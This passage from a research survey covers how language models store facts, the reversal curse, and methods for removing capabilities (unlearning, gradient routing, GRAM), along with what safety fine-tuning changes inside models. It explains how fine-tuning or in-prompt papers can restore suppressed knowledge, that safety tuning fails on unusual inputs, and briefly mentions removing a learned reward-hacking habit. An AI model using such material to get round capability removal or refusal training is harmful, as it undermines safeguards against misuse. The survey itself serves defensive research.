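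Adding facts by fine-tuning was difficult for a related reason. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover later but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network without attention showed the same forgetting, so fine-tuning probably damaged the facts stored in the MLPs. Fine-tuning on people the model already knew didn't cause this forgetting. A developer who adds new facts by fine-tuning also has to check the old ones.

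### Facts that work in one direction

A model that can give Anya's birth date when asked about her may be unable to name her when given the date. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, each worded in 30 ways. For one group, the description always came before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". On these facts, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. When the model had learned facts with the name first and was then given the description, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

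A model can easily reverse a statement that is in its prompt, so the reversal curse is a problem with stored facts rather than with logic. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" directly rewards a model for predicting B after A, but not for predicting A after B.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in training. In the biography corpus, the order is known. Allen-Zhu and Li gave their models every other fact about a person and asked for the first name, and accuracy was near zero. Rewording and shuffling, which had solved the earlier problem, did not help. Accuracy improved only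 when some of the facts came before the name in the training text.

Later work has found remedies, though they may not lead a model to store a single fact that it can use in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on reversed copies that kept names intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements that carry no new information, such as that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. A one-billion-parameter model then answered about half of the reversed questions about invented couples, compared with almost none before. Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the names, falling from near 100% for names of one token to about 10% for names of three.

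Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models that learn by filling in hidden words, so they may have to predict a name even when it comes first. These models answered many reversed questions, but accuracy fell to zero if training never hid the name. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe could not reliably tell such a pair from certain pairs of different facts. The researchers conclude that the models probably store two separate entries. If so, deleting a fact in one direction may leave it in the other, which matters for attempts to remove a capability.

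*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 large models could recall facts they had stored, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage leading up to it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25 to 33% when they had to answer without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not state directly. Models were also worse at answering reversed questions than direct ones, but did equally well on both when they could pick the answer from a list.

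The size of this gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four questions, two in each direction. The passage may also have helped a model guess. The multiple-choice result does not depend on these definitions, and it agrees with the biography experiments. An evaluator who wants to know what a model has stored should ask in both directions, offer possible answers, and let the model reason.

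### Conclusions that nobody wrote down

Models can also give answers that appear nowhere in their training text. A model trained on the fact that Alice lives in Paris may later output that she speaks French. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the premise is in the model's parameters and not in the prompt. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same mechanism produces both useful conclusions and false ones. A model trained on text about people who live in Paris and program in Java may output that Raul, who also lives in Paris, programs in Java.

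They tested this on five models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each experiment, they paired five facts with five consequences, such as five cities with five languages, and assigned every invented person to one pair. During fine-tuning, the models saw the facts about everyone but the consequences for only 20% of the people. Huang and colleagues then ranked ten candidate answers for the remaining people by probability. The table gives the average rank of the answer that fits the pattern, where 0 is the top:

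| Model | City, real language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, colour | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Ranking the ten candidates at random would give an average rank of 4.5. But five of the ten are facts rather than consequences, so a model that had learned only the type of answer to give, such as a colour, would average 2. Against that second baseline, the evidence for invented links is strong in some cases, such as Gemma with programming languages, and absent in others, such as Qwen with the wrong languages. Every model used the real link between cities and languages almost perfectly, but had probably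 learned it in pretraining.

To remove the influence of earlier knowledge, Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer from scratch on 80 people, represented by abstract tokens and divided into 20 groups of four. The training data included the consequence for only one person in each group, and the model correctly predicted the consequences for the other three. A second version failed, although it could represent exactly the same solutions. It used a single matrix where the first version, like ordinary transformers, used the product of two.

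The difference lies in which solution training prefers when several fit the data. With a single matrix, training favours small individual entries, so the entries that would link an untested person to a consequence stay uninformative. With a product, it favours a small nuclear norm, a measure that is low when a few patterns account for the whole matrix. The cheapest solution then reuses one pattern for everyone in a group. Huang and colleagues prove that the right answer beats every wrong one by a margin of at least:

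min(√(people with known consequences / people without), 1)

Here the margin on the training examples is at least 1. With one known person and three unknown ones per group, the bound is √(1/3), or about 0.58. The margin is positive whenever a group has at least one known person, which fits the finding that the large models learned some links from about four examples. The proof covers only a simplified one-layer model with fixed attention, so it suggests but does not establish why the large models behave this way.

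Whether such a conclusion counts as a hallucination depends on knowledge from outside the data. If everyone in the training text who lives in Paris and whose programming language is known uses Java, Java is a sensible guess for Raul. Training that suppressed every inference of this kind would also stop a model from concluding that Alice speaks French. The invented answers that Zucchet and colleagues found are different, because the model had read nothing about the person. More varied examples might weaken a false link between Paris and Java, but a model asked about someone it has read nothing about needs to learn to express uncertainty.

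Out-of-context reasoning also limits what developers can achieve by filtering training data. They might delete every sentence that states a dangerous conclusion but leave the premises, along with a few examples of how similar premises lead to similar conclusions. A model trained on the remaining text could then infer the deleted conclusion, and a search of the corpus would not reveal this ability.

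## Removing an ability and merely hiding it

As the invented biographies showed, a model can fail to answer a question and still have the answer in its parameters. Researchers therefore distinguish removal, which eliminates an ability, from suppression, which only stops the model from showing it. The difference matters most when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can then fine-tune the model and try to bring a suppressed ability back.

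Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal using questions that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Suppose the training text had given the other year. If the parameters left by the removal procedure would show no predictable difference, the answer is gone. In symbols:

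I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the trained parameters, U is the removal procedure, and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Nobody can calculate it for a whole language model, so researchers usually retrain the model and measure how much of the ability returns.

Deeb and Roger did this with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. They fine-tuned the model on 628 questions whose answers it was supposed to have lost, then tested it on 157 others, using facts chosen so that learning some would not help with the rest. With all three unlearning methods, accuracy on knowledge from pretraining returned to at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Most of the answers must therefore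 have stayed in the parameters. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found that even retraining on barely related text recovers some unlearned answers.

This test needs facts that are independent of one another. It doesn't work for an ability such as reading Spanish, because any Spanish text used for retraining also teaches Spanish. Researchers can still measure how much text the model needs to relearn the ability, but Deeb and Roger point out that this amount is hard to interpret without a baseline. The obvious baseline is a model that never had the ability. Researchers can make one by data filtering, which means training a model on the retain set (the data whose knowledge should be kept) without the forget set (the data whose knowledge should be removed). With tiny models, this second training run takes little compute.

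### Gradient routing on forest stories

Data filtering works only if developers find nearly all the text that teaches the ability. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed training on all the text while controlling where the model stores what it learns. Their method blocks or weakens parts of the gradient (the adjustments that training calculates for the parameters), so that text on a chosen topic mainly changes one part of the model, which researchers can then delete.

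They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model and a corpus of children's stories written by a language model. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20% of the data. The procedure had three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Route: on selected words in the forest stories, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
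3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues then retrained the model on 64 forest stories and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other forest stories. They compared this result with those from data filtering and RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on the texts it is meant to forget.

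When every forest story had a label, RMU raised the loss on forest stories the most, but retraining undid most of its effect. Data filtering, which leaves the forest stories out of training, was the most robust to retraining. Gradient routing made the model worse at all stories, and after a correction for this, it was only about as robust as RMU. Gradient routing therefore had no advantage over data filtering when the labels were complete.

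The ranking of the methods changed when some forest stories had no label and every method treated them as ordinary stories. Gradient routing then beat data filtering both before and after retraining. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. From the labelled stories, the new neurons learn features useful for any forest story. These neurons are also active on unlabelled forest stories, where they already reduce the model's prediction errors, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the model.

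A comparison with another method, DEMix, supports this explanation. There, a separate module processes each kind of data, so an unlabelled forest story never passes through the forest module. DEMix showed no absorption and failed to remove the topic unless every forest story was labelled.

Cloud and colleagues also trained a model with 700 million parameters on web text, routing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA". Deleting the chosen neurons at first raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on texts related to biological weapons (by 1.69). After brief training on general text to repair the damage and retraining on two of the weapons-related texts, the increases had shrunk to 0.03 on general text and 0.18 on the weapons-related texts. The knowledge was partly confined to the chosen neurons, but retraining on only two texts is a very weak attempt to recover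 it.

### Selective gradient masking on two languages

The first version of gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations, which changed the gradients reaching earlier parts of the model. It also let forget texts update some of the parameters that remained after deletion. Shilov and colleagues changed both behaviours in a variant called selective gradient masking, which computes the full gradient as usual, then sets it to zero for the parameters that should not learn from a given text.

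In their bilingual story model, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in every layer for Spanish, which is one thirty-second of the layer's parameters. The rules for each kind of text are:

| Text | Parameters that make the prediction | Spanish parameters | Other parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Spanish | All | Learn | Stay fixed |
| Unlabelled | All | Learn | Learn |
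| Labelled English | All except the Spanish ones | Stay fixed | Learn |

The third rule trains the model to write English without the Spanish parameters, so that setting them to zero after training does little harm to its English. The vocabulary table is exempt from the rules and is trained on both languages, because Spanish uses many tokens that rarely occur in English.

With perfect labels, a quarter of the English stories counted as labelled and the rest as unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues then moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group to simulate a classifier missing them. Data filtering got worse quickly, because even a small share of missed stories taught the model a good deal of Spanish. Selective masking got worse much more slowly and beat the 2024 version of gradient routing on both languages at every error rate.

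With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, the masked model's loss on Spanish nearly matched that of a model trained on no Spanish. Masking also made the model somewhat worse at English. Its English loss was about the same as the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

A high loss on Spanish could mean that the ability is only hidden. After the deletion, a model might give Spanish tokens very low probabilities but still retain what it learned about which of them fit together. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained one correction for each token in the vocabulary before measuring the loss. These corrections can make Spanish tokens more probable in general, but they can't teach the model which one comes next.

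### Measuring leakage

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much the unlabelled Spanish stories taught the parameters that remained. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories and increasing amounts of Spanish. This showed how much Spanish an ordinary model has to read to reach a given loss. They define leakage as:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked run

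When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the masked run included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every token the filter misses.

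The 64-million-parameter model's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 until more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Gradients in a separate model, trained with perfect labels, suggest that absorption is the reason. When Shilov and colleagues gave that model Spanish stories without masking, the gradients relative to parameter size were much larger in the Spanish part of the model than in the rest.

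They repeated the measurement with models of 8, 18 and 34 million parameters and found that leakage fell as models grew, at every rate of missing labels. They contrast this with data poisoning, where the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow.

The trend is encouraging, but it covers only an eightfold range of sizes. The Spanish part stayed the same size as the models grew, so its share of the hidden units fell from an eighth in the smallest model to a thirty-second in the largest. The amount of training text also grew with the model. The leakage figures leave out the token correction, so if the deletion made Spanish tokens artificially improbable, true leakage is higher than reported.

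The mislabelled stories were also a random sample. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual or subtle texts, and these may activate the set-aside parameters less reliably.

### Biology in Wikipedia

Spanish is probably easy to isolate, because it shares few words with English. Biology is harder to separate from medicine or chemistry. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and labeled the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

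The table expresses each model's loss as a compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 99% on biology means an ordinary model does equally well with 1% of the training computation. The last column gives the amount of biology text that brought each model back to the ordinary model's loss on biology.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects | Biology tokens to relearn |
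|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general subjects because they used the computation saved on biology to train on more general articles. Shilov and colleagues report the penalty for masking on general subjects as 5% in one place and 6% in another. Masking preserved more ability on related subjects than the strict filter and less than the weak one, although it removed more biology ability than either.

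The masked model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, about two thirds of all the biology in the original corpus, so it had to relearn the subject almost as if it had never read about it. An ordinary model treated with RMU needed only 13 million tokens, a seventh as many.

However, the masked model was slightly worse at everything, which could have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their loss on general subjects matched the masked model's. The masked model then recovered in about as many steps as the weakly filtered one, but its loss on biology fell faster at the start. They acknowledge that the deletion probably removed some of the biology only superficially, which made it easier to recover.

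A developer might also want to keep the version from before the deletion for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The standard settings were poor for this, because that version already had a compute penalty of 85% on biology. Looser masking cut that to 30% and still left a penalty of 88% after the deletion. The model learns less about a subject when training confines that subject more strictly to a small part of the model.

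### A module for each topic

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for the case where different users should have different abilities. The work was done mainly at the company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds several small modules to the MLP in each layer, one for every restricted topic. The output of the layer is:

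output = m₁ E₁(input) + m₂ E₂(input) + … + mₙ Eₙ(input)

E₁ is the core MLP, which is always on, so m₁ is always 1. The other E terms are the topic modules, and each of their m values is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Two settings control training:

- When the model reads text on a restricted topic, the core and that topic's module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, but the shared parameters learn only with a probability called the auxiliary spread.
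- When the model reads general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on too. This teaches the model to handle general text whichever modules are on.

The auxiliary spread sets the balance between sharing and isolation. Roland and colleagues measured results with a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training run needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.5 means that the ordinary model did equally well halfway through. As the spread rose from 0 to 1 in the story test, the ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose module was on, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics whose module was off.

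The main story test used SimpleStories, whose stories have topic labels, and a 26-million-parameter model. Four of the 48 topics, including alien encounters and cultural traditions, had their own modules, and the spread was 0.3. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five other methods, including these three:

- Data filtering, with a separate model for each of five configurations (one topic kept, or none).
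- LoRA, which adds small sets of parameters to a model trained only on the other 44 topics, then trains those additions on one restricted topic.
- MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on forget texts as uncertain as possible.

The table gives average compute ratios over the five configurations. For the last column, Roland and colleagues retrained each model for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each forgotten topic.

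| Method | General topics | Kept topic | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering, and it needed one training run instead of five. MaxEnt mostly hid the topics, since a short retraining restored nearly all of the model's ability on them. Of the four methods in the table, LoRA has the lowest ratios on forgotten topics, but it is clearly worse on general ones, so part of its apparent forgetting comes from the model being weaker overall.

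The filtered model's 0.78 also shows that there was little to remove. It had never read a story labelled with the forgotten topics, yet it predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did more than three quarters of the way through training. Apart from its topic, a story about aliens is much like any other, with characters, dialogue and an ending. The test shows that deleting a module can closely reproduce the effect of never training on a topic, but it can't establish that this works for a large body of specialised knowledge.

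### From stories to dual-use text

Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. The general text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the restricted ones. Otherwise, a model without the virology module might have done badly on virology papers only because it had never learned how papers are laid out.

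GRAM again came close to data filtering on general, kept and forgotten subjects, and it resisted retraining about as well. LoRA did the same, but retraining reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt. GRAM and LoRA differed most clearly when subjects were combined. With all four modules on, GRAM predicted virology as well as with the virology module alone, although training had never used that combination. LoRA became worse at every subject when all its additions were active. Because GRAM's four modules can be switched on or off in any combination, one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

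A test on real text with missing labels reproduced the earlier finding. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. GRAM trained on the unlabelled half with every module on, while filtering and LoRA treated it as general text. The compute ratio on forgotten subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for the other two. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. It also needed much smaller modules than in the main test to get these results, so developers may have to adjust the design to the quality of their labels.

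Finally, Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping only virology among the restricted subjects. GRAM performed much like data filtering at every size. As the models grew, those without a subject fell further behind ordinary models of the same size in that subject. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general features of language, which filtered models can learn from other text, while larger models gain more from specialised knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found that filtering becomes more effective with scale. For its largest models, learning the filtered subject took more than 7,000 times as much computation when individual tokens were removed, compared with about 30 times when whole documents were removed.

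These results are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues add in their summary on Anthropic's research blog that the larger models are still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. Absolute ability matters more for misuse risk, because a large model that does far worse than its unfiltered counterpart may still be better at virology than a small unfiltered one.

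The increasing resistance to retraining also depends partly on the test, which used about half a million tokens of retraining text per subject at every model size. That is roughly a fifth of the text on the subject that the smallest ordinary model was trained on, but only 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with a large model would probably collect more text.

The two largest sizes had only one run each, and GRAM's result on the kept subject at 5 billion parameters does not fit the other results. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from different texts. In the smaller runs, gradients from general text had diluted what the modules learned, so the researchers compensated by training on extra restricted text. They fixed the dilution for the largest run but kept the extra text. At 200 million parameters, the same fix raised the ratio on kept subjects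 from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio on forgotten ones. The trend in forgetting is therefore more reliable than the trend in retention.

### Models that already have the knowledge

All these methods need training from scratch, so they can't help with a model that has already learned a dangerous subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied similar masking rules to finished models with 26 to 35 billion parameters. In these models, each layer has many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. The researchers added eight experts per layer, trained only these on hazardous text, and trained the original experts on general text. They then deleted the new experts and used a light version of RMU to clean up what remained.

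On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing earns 25%, one model scored 80.8% with the new experts and 32.4% without them. After further fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, its score without them rose to 42.8%, while the score of a version treated only with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. Jin and colleagues kept the new experts attached while fine-tuning their own model and deleted them afterwards. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can continue training without restoring much of the knowledge, but not whether an outsider could restore it by fine-tuning the published model.

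In another model, Intern-S2, moving knowledge proved much harder than confining it from the start. Deleting the new experts lowered the model's score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. The cleanup lowered it to 29.6%, but it rose again to 55.0% after the general fine-tuning. Much of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the original parameters. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use gradient routing to remove a behavior rather than knowledge, namely a learned habit of exploiting flaws in how a task awards points.

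### Limits that better masking would not fix

None of the tests, from stories to GRAM, measured a dangerous ability directly. Spanish, Wikipedia biology and Lisp are proxies, and Shilov and colleagues note that their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of hazardous knowledge. Biology also made up a larger share of their corpus than dangerous text probably does in practice. Like Roland and colleagues, they relied on loss, which usually predicts performance on real tasks but may miss a few crucial facts. It is also unknown whether the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models and may never do so.

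Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate, because a model can infer missing conclusions from the facts that remain. Deleting general biology along with virology would make the model useless to most biologists. Experiments on stories can't measure how serious this problem is, because the stories' topics share almost no specialised knowledge. In the Wikipedia test, targeting biology also caused losses in medicine and chemistry.

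Even after complete removal, a model can use information in its prompt. Someone can paste in a virology paper and ask for help with the method, and a capable model may follow the paper even if it learned none of the content in training. Other researchers have found this weakness in filtered models, and Shilov and colleagues expect it in theirs. They therefore propose using selective masking alongside safeguards that act on user inputs and model outputs.

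## What safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

Safety fine-tuning teaches a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. It might change the model's abilities, or it might leave them in place and add a small switch that controls whether the model uses them. The unlearning experiments suggest a switch, since retraining brought back most of the knowledge that researchers had tried to erase. But those experiments don't show what the fine-tuning did inside the model, which researchers can study in a tiny model by looking for the switch directly.

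### A wrapper around an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used tasks so simple that they knew which ability each model started with. In one, they pretrained a small transformer to count how often the letter a occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count b. In some runs every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could learn to count b or take a shortcut:

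answer = (number of a's) + 1

When pretraining had included almost no counting of b, the fine-tuned model did well on strings with this pattern and badly on strings without it. It had apparently kept its old counting ability and learned to add one to the result. Jain and colleagues call a small change on top of an existing ability a wrapper.

They then looked for the wrapper inside the model. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at its new task. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the activations. The setup favoured wrappers because the old ability almost solved the new task. In a related test on transformers whose parameters came directly from a program, a higher learning rate changed what the model attended to, but only when the two counts had no fixed relation.

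Jain and colleagues also pretrained models to write TinyStories with requested features, then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. Probes could still detect twists, and the models quickly relearned to write them. One fine-tuning method cut the share of stories with twists to 12%, matching a control model pretrained without twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share was 44% or 56%, depending on the earlier learning rate, compared with 31% for the control. However, nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories, and the difference is two to four stories. The loss is better evidence because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

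### Unsafe combinations in an artificial language

A safety fine-tuned model must recognise which requests to refuse. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built a synthetic task to study this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* They split a request into an operator, the thing to do, and an operand, the thing to do it to. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are safe, so whether a request is safe depends on both parts.

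In the synthetic version, each request has two operators and an operand of 15 to 25 tokens. The operand comes from a probabilistic grammar, which gives each choice between its rules a probability. Each operator replaces every token with another according to a fixed table, and the model has to apply both operators in turn. Without the tokens that mark its parts, one sample string begins:

> Operators: ( £
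>
> Operand: 2n 2o 2p 3b 3a …
>
> Answer: 2p 2q 2n 2a 2b …

The grammar has two groups of branches, one representing mostly harmless subjects and the other mostly dangerous ones. Of the ten operators used in safety fine-tuning, two are safe with any operand, two are unsafe with any operand, and six are safe only with operands from the first group. A request counts as unsafe when both its operators are unsafe for its operand.

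During safety fine-tuning, the right answer to a safe request stays the same. For an unsafe request, every token of the answer becomes a single "null" token, which stands for stock phrases such as "I can't assist". Jain and colleagues used a model with about three million parameters and six layers. Pretraining it and teaching it to follow instructions took just over eight hours on one graphics card. They then compared three methods of safety fine-tuning:

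- Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss on the preferred answer.
- Unlearning does the same but also raises the loss on the rejected answer, which for an unsafe request is the one that carries it out.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than it did before safety fine-tuning.

With all three methods, the models got at least 98.6% of answer tokens right on safe requests and output the null token at least 99.6% of the time on unsafe ones.

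### How the weights change

To see what had changed, Jain and colleagues subtracted the old weights of the MLPs in the last two layers from the new ones. (Weights are the parameters that multiply a layer's inputs.) They broke the difference for each matrix into the same kind of pieces as parameter decomposition uses, each with an input direction v and an output direction u:

new output = W a + σ₁ (v₁ · a) u₁ + σ₂ (v₂ · a) u₂ + …

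Here a is the list of numbers entering the MLP, W is the old matrix, and σ is the strength of each piece.

Unsafe requests contained much more of the main v directions than safe ones did, so the change strongly affected unsafe requests and had almost no effect on safe ones. This is the study's best evidence for a switch.

The u directions lay mostly in the left null space of W, which contains the directions in which the layer's output is always zero. For example, if a layer's third output is always zero, a signal there must come from something new. The measurements show that safety fine-tuning adds a signal to unsafe requests that the old layer could not have produced. The paper's abstract refers simply to the null space, which ordinarily means the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zeros. If a layer adds the first two of three numbers and ignores the third, an input with only a third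 number is in the null space.

This result needs a baseline because even a random weight change would lie mostly in the left null space. The first matrix of each MLP maps 192 numbers to 768, so before fine-tuning its outputs span at most 192 of the 768 dimensions, and the left null space contains the other 576 or more. Jain and colleagues therefore fine-tuned another model on ordinary instructions, without null tokens. Its weight change lay less in the left null space than the changes from safety fine-tuning did.

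The added signal separates the activations of safe and unsafe requests into two clusters. Jain and colleagues gave each request a score:

score = distance from the average unsafe request − distance from the average safe request

A request's score is its distance from the unsafe average minus its distance from the safe average, so a request at distances of 5 and 2 scores +3. After safety fine-tuning, safe requests had positive scores and unsafe ones had negative scores, especially in the deeper layers. The gap between safe and unsafe scores was wider with unlearning and DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. Clusters near the end of the model are weak evidence by themselves, because the model has to output the same token for every unsafe request and many different tokens for safe ones. But when Jain and colleagues added increasing proportions of the weight change to the model from before fine-tuning,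 the gap widened steadily, which links the clusters to the weight change.

The weight change from safety fine-tuning had little effect on some unusual inputs, and the models carried out unsafe requests as if they were safe.

### Checks on Llama models

Jain and colleagues then compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions, using short prompts made of an operator and an operand, such as "design" and "cycle". They wrote about 50 prompts of each kind and had GPT-4 extend these to 500 safe and 500 unsafe ones. They repeated only some of their tests:

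| Finding in the synthetic model | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe requests form clusters | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| The weight change lies mostly in the left null space | Consistent, but no baseline | Not reported |
| Activations change more for unsafe requests | Confirmed | Not reported |
| Adding more of the weight change widens the gap | Confirmed | Not reported |
| The weight change acts mainly on unsafe requests | Not reported | Not reported |
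| Small shifts in an unsafe input affect the output less | Not reported | Not reported |

The clusters are the best supported of these results. Llama-2 did not form such clusters before fine-tuning, so the wording of the prompts alone cannot explain them. The models may still have responded to single words instead of combinations of words, because most of the unsafe prompts printed in the paper have verbs that suggest harm on their own, such as "steal" or "poison".

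The weight result is less informative. In Llama-2 7B, the first MLP matrices map 4,096 inputs to 11,008 outputs, so even a random change would lie mostly in the left null space. Meta also released no version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, so the difference between the base and chat models includes the effects of all the assistant training.

### What later studies found in larger models

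In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after post-training, the training that follows pretraining. To find where Llama-3.1-8B stores facts, they took a false statement, replaced its activations one position and layer at a time with those from a matching true statement, and noted where this moved the answer towards "true". The maps of these effects for the base and post-trained models had correlations of at least 0.98. A probe trained to detect true statements in the base model also worked almost as well on the post-trained model as a probe trained on that model.

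Refusal had changed much more. When Du and colleagues added the finished model's own refusal direction to its activations, the model refused every harmless request. Adding the base model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8%. This fits the idea that fine-tuning adds a new refusal mechanism and leaves old knowledge in place. However, the base model already refused 21% of harmful requests, and adding its refusal direction to an intermediate model, which had been through supervised fine-tuning only, made that model refuse 85% of harmless ones. The new mechanism may therefore build on something learned in pretraining.

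*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) followed the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model through its released training stages. The base model rarely refused. A working refusal direction was present after supervised fine-tuning and stayed nearly the same through the later stages.

Post-training can change a model's answers through weights in its early layers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes of the models' activations distinguished the two kinds of text, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. For two model families with checkpoints from each stage, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and traced the change to weights in the early layers. The task is unrelated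 to refusal, but the result is a reason to look for safety changes in earlier layers as well as the last ones, where Jain and colleagues did most of their weight analysis.

Whether such changes count as new abilities depends partly on the definition. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis more precise by measuring how long a program has to be to get strong performance from a model. Post-training made the necessary programs much shorter, so by this measure it makes existing abilities much easier to use.

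### Is there a separate safety part?

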